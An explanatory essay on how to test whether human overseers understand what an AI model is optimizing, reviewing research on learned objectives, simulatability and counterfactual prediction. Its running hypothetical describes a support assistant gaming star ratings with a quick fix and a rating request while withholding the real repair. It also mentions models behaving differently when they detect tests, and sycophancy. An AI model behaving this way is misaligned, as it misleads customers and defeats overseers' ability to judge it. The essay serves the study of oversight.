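# Testing whether human overseers understand what an AI model is optimizing

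## What does it mean to understand what a model is optimizing?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Companies rely on it, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it. An overseer is anyone whose job is to approve, correct, block or escalate what the system does, or to decide whether to put it into use. Oversight usually depends on the assumption that overseers know what the system is optimizing. If they are wrong about this, they may approve many good outputs and then approve a bad one for the same reasons.

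### Who oversees, and what they have to know

For example, a home internet company might use a language model, a system that produces text, to answer its support chat. The assistant explains bills, resets accounts, restarts lines and proposes refunds, and customers rate each chat from one to five stars. Four people oversee it. A support agent approves each refund before it is paid. A senior colleague reads a sample of replies and corrects the wrong ones. An engineer can switch the assistant off, and a product manager decides whether each new version goes live.

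*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight jobs into layers. In real-time oversight, people halt, change or override single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers watch the system's behaviour across many outputs and retrain or redesign it. In a separate layer, compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. Many overseers have none of these jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) are also overseers, because the agent repeatedly stops to ask them for permission.

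The four decisions require different knowledge. Correcting a reply requires the least, because the senior colleague has to know the right answer about the bill but often needs no view of what the assistant is optimizing. Approving a refund requires more, because the agent relies on the assistant's account of the case and has to judge how far to trust it. The engineer considering a shutdown needs to know whether a fault will come back, which depends on what caused it. The product manager has the hardest job, predicting how the assistant will behave in future chats. Testing before release should help, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

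Overseers also see different parts of a model's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the gap doesn't prove that users are careless. It may be partly because a plan gives users something to disagree with, while a single command shows little of its purpose.

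*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, "epistemic access", self-control, and the intention to do the job. Epistemic access means that overseers know enough about the situation they are deciding on, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions are available and what each would do. They may be ignorant of a good deal as long as they know enough to achieve their purpose. By this standard, the support agent doesn't need to follow the arithmetic inside the network, but does need to know enough to tell which refunds are worth stopping. Sterz and colleagues don't explicitly list the system's goals among the things an overseer must know, but Mitchell and colleagues say that someone who approves an AI agent's actions has to keep in mind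 its goals, its current state and what it has already done.

### Three things that people call the objective

The internet company's intended goal was to solve its customers' problems. Nobody could check every chat to see whether the problem was solved, so the developers trained the assistant on the star ratings instead. The ratings supplied the reward function, the rule that scores behaviour during training. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this "mismatched objectives" and give the example of a clinical system that optimizes cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

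The objective that matters to an overseer is whatever the finished assistant's behaviour works toward across all the situations it meets. It may match the intended goal, the reward function, or neither.

It is tempting to skip this last step and reason that since the developers trained the assistant on ratings, it must be after ratings. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a small example of why that doesn't follow. An agent learns to navigate mazes, and its reward is

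$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if it reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. So a different rule,

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if it reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

gives exactly the same score in every one of those mazes. Training works only on the scores, and the scores cannot separate the two rules. Put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, and it might go to the door or it might go to the red thing. Once training is over the reward function has no further hold on what the agent does.

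The support assistant is in the same position. If it earned stars during training mostly by solving problems, training on stars could have produced an assistant that works toward solved problems or one that works toward stars. An overseer can't find out which by reading the reward function.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training criterion the "base objective" and the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve the "behavioural objective". They define the behavioural objective as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. A system may also have a "mesa-objective", a goal that it represents internally and uses to choose among possible outputs. A bottle cap has no mesa-objective, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. One could say the cap's behavioural objective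 is to act like a bottle cap, but that only repeats what the cap does. Attributing an objective to a system is useful when the objective is much shorter than the list of behaviours it covers and also correctly predicts behaviour in new cases.

### Whether a language model has one stable objective

Some researchers doubt that language models have objectives of that useful kind. On one view, a model generates text and can take on any number of characters, but has no single set of aims underlying them.

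Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case on the other side. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, many times over. Then they fitted a utility model to the choices. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

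$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, each option is equally likely to be chosen. A good fit means that a single ranking underlies the scattered choices. The fit was better for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense".

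Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think a ranking fitted to a fixed set of choices is too easy to obtain to be good evidence of coherent values. They took statements from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive in one respect. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They compared 100 of these ladders with 30 fixed statements and counted how often the model's preference for the statement never fell as it became more attractive. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of the curves with reasoning off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions (54.1% and 74.3%), which is some evidence against the idea that coherence increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, since one slight drop across the seven versions fails a curve, but a model with settled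 values should still fail less often than this.

A model might also have a coherent preference ranking that doesn't affect how well it performs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, with the fitted rankings predicting 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, because texts written after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

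None of this settles much about the support assistant. These experiments test choices among sentences about the world at large, and an assistant could consistently pursue good ratings without making those choices consistently. Evidence from agents performing tasks is mixed too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model steered through a grid to a goal square, and one version of the grid included a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. It is hard to say whether the key was a second, weaker objective or just a distraction, but the label may not matter much to an overseer who knows about the key.

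So evaluators have to establish whether a particular model has a single stable objective in a particular job. If it doesn't, understanding the model means knowing how different circumstances affect its behaviour, and a test can't score answers to "which goal is it pursuing?" because none is correct.

### Why watching the assistant may not reveal its objective

Suppose the support assistant does have one objective, either to solve customers' problems or to earn high ratings. With either objective, it would send a reset link to a customer who forgot a password and politely explain a charge to a customer who didn't understand it. In most chats, the best way to please the customer is to fix the problem, so both objectives produce the same reply.

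Now suppose a customer writes that the connection keeps dropping. The cause is bad wiring in the building, and a repair will take two weeks. An assistant that optimizes for solved problems books the repair and tells the customer about the wait. One that optimizes for ratings restarts the line, which helps for an hour, adds a small credit, and invites the customer to rate the chat while everything is working. The second chat is shorter and friendlier and ends in five stars, so an overseer reading the transcripts would probably mark it as a success. There is some reason to expect cases like this in practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validate people more readily than other humans do, over less sycophantic ones.

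Reading more transcripts doesn't help much, because replies that both goals would have produced equally often are no evidence for either, however many there are. Even the dropped connection is ambiguous, since an assistant that tries to fix the fault but misdiagnoses it would also restart the line. Arghal and colleagues list this as a general weakness of judging goals by behaviour, since failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a different aim. They also list the worse problem that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal for now.

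According to Arghal and colleagues, an agent's behaviour can in principle identify its goal if everything relevant is observable, the agent pursues the goal optimally, the goal carries over perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments and run the agent in them. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An overseer has some hope of meeting only the last one, at least in part, for example by writing a hundred messages like the one about the wiring and reading the replies. The support agent who only works through the daily queue can't do this, because they don't choose the cases.

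### From a picture in the head to a test

Overseers form a mental model of an AI system, a working picture of how it behaves and why. Researchers can't inspect this mental model directly, so they test it by having people use it. The usual measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the AI system's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) value simulatability in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because successful prediction indicates that a person understands why the system produces its outputs.

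The support assistant shows the limit of that inference. An overseer who believes it works toward solved problems, when it actually works toward ratings, will still predict the password and billing chats correctly. Only the dropped connection would reveal the error. A simulatability score therefore depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks, and inputs drawn at random from ordinary traffic will tend to make a wrong mental model look accurate.

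It also matters who takes the test and what task they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation for explanations of machine-learning models, and these levels fit tests of overseers well enough.

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users on real tasks. The company's own support agents would decide on real refunds, and the tester would count the bad ones they let through.
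- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks, and lay people will do. Volunteers might read a dozen chats and guess the assistant's next reply. This is cheaper and easier to control.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The tester computes some formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few factors an explanation mentions.

The last of these involves no people, so it can't measure anyone's understanding. At best it measures something that earlier studies with people have tied to understanding. The middle level is also limited, because guessing replies is only an easier-to-measure proxy for the decision that matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the question of which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one.

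Five kinds of test are in use. In forward prediction, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual prediction, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the output would be if the input changed in a stated way. In goal identification, the person says which of several objectives the model is pursuing. In a planted-flaw test, the tester deliberately puts a defect into a model or its output and sees whether the person finds it. In self-report, people rate their own understanding, and the tester can then check their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy.

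*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several of these and warns against relying on self-report alone, since it conveys users' opinions and not whether an explanation works in practice. The paper also finds that people asked to predict an agent's next action may simply guess, and that a goal test requires several agents, each trained on a different reward function. A goal test also treats the agent's reward function as the right answer, and the red doors show that it may not be.

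None of the five tests directly measures how well people do their jobs. The support agent has to decide whether to issue the refund, and the product manager has to decide whether to release the new version. Do people who score higher on any of these tests make better decisions of this kind?

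## Can the overseer predict what the model will do next?

Forward prediction is the simplest of the five tests. A customer of the internet company asks for a refund, and before the assistant replies, the support agent writes down whether the assistant will propose one. The tester compares the guess with what the assistant does, repeats this over a few dozen chats and calculates the percentage of correct guesses. This percentage is hard to interpret because people can score well while knowing very little about the model.

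### How the test works

Researchers developed the test mainly to find out whether explanations help people. An explanation here is information, usually generated by a program, about why a model produced a particular output. Hase and Bansal ran the test in four phases.

1. People study 16 examples. Each shows an input, the correct answer and the model's output.
2. They see new inputs and predict the model's output for each, without looking back at the examples.
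3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation beside each one.
4. They predict the model's outputs for the inputs from phase 2 a second time.

The result is the gain over the baseline:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy in phase 4} - \text{accuracy in phase 2}.$$

The baseline is useful in its own right because it measures how well people can predict a model's behavior after only watching it for a while, which is how most overseers get to know one. The gain shows whether an explanation improves their predictions.

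### Why the controls matter

Suppose the assistant either proposes a refund or refuses one, and makes the correct decision 90% of the time. A support agent who knows the refund policy but has never seen the assistant work can score 90% by predicting the correct decision in every chat. Yet this agent foresees none of the assistant's errors, which are the reason for having an overseer.

The remedy is to balance the test so that the assistant is right on half of the items. With only two possible answers, an agent who always gives the correct one then scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

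Balancing also makes real knowledge easier to see. Let $a$ be the share of test items on which the model is right, $d$ the share of its errors that a person foresees, and $f$ the share of its correct outputs on which the person wrongly expects an error. Then

$$\text{score} = a(1-f) + (1-a)d.$$

In ordinary traffic, where the model is right 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$), an agent who foresees half of the errors and raises no false alarms scores 95%, only five points more than one who foresees none. On a balanced test, their scores are 75% and 50%. Balancing matters more for better models, because the difference in ordinary traffic shrinks to one point when the model is right 98% of the time.

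However, a balanced score does not estimate how often the agent will be right in practice. Hase and Bansal also made sure that participants knew about the balancing, which led the participants to expect far more errors than an overseer normally would.

Someone can beat 50% on a balanced test without having learned anything about the model, just by making the same mistakes it does. A sarcastic film review, for example, might fool both the reader and the classifier. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues accounted for this by first measuring the intuition their 200 lay participants already had, asking them to judge a set of cases before they saw any of the model's outputs.

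Examples that have been explained to participants must not reappear as test items, because many explanations give away the model's output. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for both. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, an explanation that only encodes the model's output. People who saw it would predict the output perfectly without understanding anything about the model.

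People must also answer every item. If they can skip items, they will answer only where an explanation clearly applies, and an explanation that covers very few cases will look excellent. Requiring an answer means the score includes some guesses, but the tester knows that guessing on a two-answer test scores about 50%.

### What explanations added

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted two small neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular data, such as a person's age and job, to say whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

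- LIME lists the words or facts that pushed the output one way or the other, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- Prototype shows the most similar case that the model has stored.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would flip the output.
- Composite combines all four.

Some students also took a counterfactual test on edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Ten students returned for a second dataset and method. The 39 tests produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual.

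The table gives the baseline accuracy in per cent and then each method's gain in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns split the responses by type of test, and the last two split the same responses by type of data.

| | Forward | Counterfactual | Text | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.7 ± 6.2 | 63.1 ± 7.9 | 62.7 ± 7.1 | 70.7 ± 7.0 |
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** |
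| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. LIME's gain on tabular data pools both types of test, and Prototype's comes from the counterfactual test, so neither is a gain in forward prediction alone.

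Even these two results may be due to chance. The table contains 20 comparisons, and at the 5% level, one of them would look significant on average even if no explanation had any effect. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025. LIME's p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the explanation had no effect) was 0.014, and Prototype's was 0.032, so neither passes. The correction is strict, particularly here, because every response counts in two columns. The study gives some reason to look again at LIME on tabular data, but it doesn't establish that LIME works.

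It doesn't establish that the other explanations fail either. The 39 tests were spread over ten pairs of method and dataset, or about four per pair. LIME's true effect on forward prediction could plausibly be anywhere from a three-point loss to a 15-point gain. Memory may also have affected the results, because some students reported trouble remembering what they had learned once the examples were out of sight.

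One counterfactual item shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The network had called a review positive, and Anchor's explanation was a rule with the word "bittersweet" as its condition. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave the students no basis for predicting the network's answer. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

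Hase and Bansal also had students rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output, and checked whether higher ratings went with more accurate counterfactual predictions. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. There may be a small relationship that the study couldn't detect. But students rated Composite among the best explanations, and it produced no clear gain anywhere. A company that picks an explanation tool by asking its overseers which one they like could easily pick one that doesn't help them.

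### Explanations of image classifiers

Colin and colleagues had two main objections to this design. The same people always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice or a second look at the examples could explain part of any gain. Showing people the correct answers during learning could also bias them, because they are supposed to be learning what the model does.

Their own experiments, with 1,150 online participants, removed the correct answers and put different people in each condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some also saw heatmaps marking the parts of each image that had most influenced the model. To test whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention, a control group saw heatmaps of whatever was visually striking in the image, which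 had nothing to do with the model. This group did about as well as people without heatmaps, or slightly worse.

Colin and colleagues scored each method by dividing the accuracy of people who had trained with its heatmaps by the accuracy of people who had trained without any. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

The study tested three models, each on a different pair of categories. The first model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After their last round of training, people who had trained without heatmaps correctly predicted the model's outputs 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had trained with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM, a score of about 1.3. Heatmaps also helped people predict the second model, which sorted two families of leaves, but the gain was smaller. No method produced a significant gain with the third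 model, which often confused two species of fox.

Colin and colleagues think the fox result arose because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. Learning that a model relies on the ears is little use if both foxes have similar ears and nobody knows which feature of the ears matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the regions they marked looked alike in both categories, though with only three pairs of categories the explanation is plausible but unproven. The evidence points away from another possible explanation, that the heatmaps misrepresented the model. Researchers often measure a heatmap's faithfulness by removing the pixels it marks as important and seeing how far the model's confidence falls. More faithful heatmaps didn't help people more, and if anything they helped slightly less.

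The husky result is the most encouraging one for oversight. The model got half of the images wrong, so knowing a husky from a wolf was not enough to score well. People had to notice that the model was using the wrong evidence, and with the right heatmap many of them apparently did.

### Predicting what a language model will answer

All of these classifiers chose between two labels, whereas a language model can write anything, so researchers usually have people predict only whether the model will answer correctly or which of a few options it will choose. Studies with people are hard to run on a large scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that recent work often replaces the human predictors with language models.

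Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a single answer by a language model. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones, changing people's beliefs about how the model would do on another question an estimated 46% of the time, compared with 32% for right answers.

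When users infer what a model can do from what they have seen it do, a more capable model can make more mistakes in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may give it all their math problems, including the single-variable calculus it can't do. The first model would make fewer mistakes for this user, because they would give it only arithmetic.

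To check whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. The second finding is weak because the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca, and the expectations came from a program that the researchers had trained to imitate their participants.

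Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people guess wrong because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. The researchers had 911 people predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular school mathematics problems, and another 222 predict the same for a randomly chosen person. ChatGPT's success on these problems was unrelated to how difficult humans found them, but people still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. As difficulty rose, their predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person.

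Experience didn't correct this in a further experiment, where participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw whether each choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% correct against 66%) and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. At the end, 34% of participants gave every problem to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain black box. A friendly name and a chat window, which many products have, may make overseers worse at learning from the results they see.

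These studies concern what a model is able to do. An overseer who wants to know a model's objective also has to predict what it will choose when no answer is objectively correct. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested this in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They gave 300 people nine economic problems, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or how much to bet on a gamble. Participants then predicted what the AI chatbot GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in those problems and one more, and earned a bonus for each prediction that came close.

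The predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. One problem was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated 57% of the time and predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. In another problem, people underestimated the model's generosity. They gave away 27 of their 100 tokens on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49.

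He and colleagues measured this with the average human choice $X$, the average prediction $P$ and the model's average choice $Y$:

$$r = \frac{|P - X|}{|P - X| + |P - Y|}.$$

If people predict the model perfectly, $r$ is 1, and if they predict that it will choose exactly as humans do, $r$ is 0. In all nine problems, $r$ was between 0.08 and 0.20. People also expected the model to share their own tastes, with generous people expecting it to be generous and gamblers expecting it to gamble. People who had used AI more did not predict its choices any better. When a separate group of 300 predicted other people's choices, their average predictions were far more accurate.

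These participants predicted GPT-4o's choices without having seen any of them, so the experiment measures what people assume about a model before watching it. A new overseer starts with similar assumptions. The specific gaps between prediction and behavior were found in a model that is now several generations old, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's habit of projecting their own preferences will last longer than these gaps, since people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same model however it behaves.

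Teaching may help people predict when a model will fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use the language model GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large.

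The average gain did not hold for every topic. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. The study was also small, drew on the researchers' acquaintances, and had no group that answered twice without the teaching, so practice may explain part of the gain. Recent evidence on a model's own explanations is more favourable. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that these explanations helped people predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, which is a counterfactual test.

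### Learning a model's habits without its purpose

Mindlin and colleagues distinguish functional understanding (enough to use a system or predict what it will do) from structural understanding (knowing how it works). Prediction tests measure functional understanding, which may be all anyone needs for the husky classifier. Once people know that it sorts images by their background, there is no further purpose to discover.

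But if the support assistant works toward ratings and only one chat in ten is like the one about the bad wiring, an overseer who thinks it works toward solved problems still scores 90% in ordinary traffic. The tester can fix this as before by balancing the test, this time so that half of the items are chats in which the two objectives lead to different replies. The overseer's score then drops to 50%, which reveals the mistake.

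A high score on this balanced test would still be ambiguous, because the overseer might only have noticed during the learning phase that the assistant restarts the line and adds a small credit when a fault keeps coming back. Knowing that habit is enough to predict what the assistant will do in every chat about a recurring fault. Keeping test items separate from learning examples doesn't help, because the new chats are of the same kind as the old ones.

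Testing the overseer on a different kind of chat might help. For example, a customer asks whether an outage will be over by the evening, when the engineers expect it to last until the next day. Knowing the habit about restarting lines doesn't help the overseer predict the reply. An overseer who knows that the assistant works toward ratings can predict that it will say something reassuring. But so can an overseer who thinks it has merely learned to avoid giving bad news, so even a correct prediction about a new kind of case doesn't prove that the overseer has identified the objective.

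## Can the overseer predict what would change the model's behaviour?

In a counterfactual test, the overseer predicts what the model would have done if a case had been different. Suppose the support agent has read the chat about the bad wiring, in which the assistant restarted the line, added a credit and asked for a rating. The tester asks what the assistant would have done if the customer had promised to rate the chat next week instead. An agent who thinks the assistant works toward high ratings will predict that it would have booked the repair, because a restarted line would have failed again by then. An agent who thinks the assistant misdiagnosed the fault will predict that it would still have restarted the line, and so will an agent who has only noticed that it always does this when a fault keeps coming back.

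All three agents would make the same prediction about the next ordinary chat of this kind. The "what if" question separates them because it changes only one thing, and their predictions depend on whether they think that change affects what the assistant does. If the assistant now books the repair, the timing of the rating probably made the difference, since nothing else changed. Two chats from the daily queue differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely shows which difference mattered.

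As in forward prediction, the overseer can answer correctly while being wrong about the objective, because an assistant that takes more care with any customer who plans to come back would also book the repair. The tester can check for this with another change, such as a customer who will come back next week but never rates chats.

### How the test works

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to self-explanations, the reasons a language model gives for its own answers.

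1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes several related questions.
3. People who have seen the original question, the answer and the explanation infer how the model will answer each related question. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, they say so.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the testers compare its answers with what people inferred.

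The third step is harder than it looks because people disagree about what an explanation implies. A model might explain that monkeys don't outlive humans because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some participants thought this settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told participants to ask whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and to use common knowledge only to fill gaps. Even with these instructions, participants agreed with each other only moderately.

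Precision is the share of inferred answers that match the model's. If an explanation settles $n$ of the related questions, $h_i$ is the answer a person infers for question $i$, and $o_i$ is the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions where } h_i = o_i}{n}.$$

Generality measures how varied those $n$ questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of questions}.$$

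The explanation "humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more kinds of people and food. Testers need to measure both generality and precision, since an explanation could be very precise but cover only a few near-identical cases.

However, precision has no baseline, so it can't measure how much people learned from the explanation. Measuring that requires the gain, which is again accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it.

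### Explanations that are true but misleading

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would give the same answer about pork belly, but when the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, it answered no.

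The explanation contained no obvious factual error, so a senior colleague checking replies for accuracy would probably have passed it. The reader's mistake was to think that GPT-4 based its first answer on a general rule about pork that it would also apply to the second question.

People fairly often inferred the model's answers incorrectly. On yes/no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge, their inferences matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time. For GPT-4, the figure was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. In a second task, the model chose which of two replies people would prefer, and another AI model, rather than people, inferred its choices. Those inferences were correct 85–86% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 92–93% for GPT-4.

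When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also had people explain their own answers and then answer the related questions themselves. Precision was 91.5% for these explanations and 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples. People are not perfectly consistent with their own explanations either, but predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were wrong about twice as often.

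Explanations that people found more plausible were not noticeably more precise. Chen and colleagues had people rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and logical coherence, then compared four explanations of each question to see whether the more plausible ones were more precise. The correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so they were noisy but partly consistent. Each explanation's precision was also noisy because it was based on only a handful of questions. This could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. If the relationship is weak or absent, training a model to give explanations that people approve of may make them more convincing without making the model easier to predict.

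### Predicting longer answers

The support assistant writes paragraphs, and nobody can predict a paragraph word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, checked the content instead. Suppose a model explains that its summary of a news story covers the key event and any quotes. If another story also contains a key event and quotes, the model's summary of that story should cover them too. The researchers split each explanation into points, kept only new inputs to which all the points applied, and counted how many points appeared in the new output.

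Student annotators did this for GPT-4 Turbo on two tasks. Each cell gives the figure for explanations given before the output, followed by the figure for explanations given after it.

| | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that summarizing is a skill a model can apply in much the same way to every story, whereas medical advice depends on details. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might advise them to stop taking it. The support assistant probably does both kinds of work. Its tone may be easy to predict across chats, while its refunds depend on the details of each case.

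Both sets of scores need some caution. The method worked poorly on the medical task. GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and it split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. Anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event, so the news scores might have been high even without the explanations. The study had no group that predicted the content before seeing an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

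### What people gained from explanations

Hong and Roth measured how much a model's explanations help people predict its answers, as Hase and Bansal had done for small classifiers. Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The students saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

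Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. On the scale the students used, 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident".

The two-point accuracy gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Each phase covered about 700 predictions, so the gain amounts to roughly 14 more correct answers. If the two phases were independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about five points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a three-point loss to a seven-point gain. Using the same questions in both phases can narrow that margin, but only if few answers switched between right and wrong. If more than about 50 of the 700 did, a net gain of 14 would not be significant. Each student also made many predictions, and one person's errors tend to be similar, which adds to the uncertainty. Hong and Roth report no significance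 test for the gain and acknowledge that their sample was small for detecting small effects.

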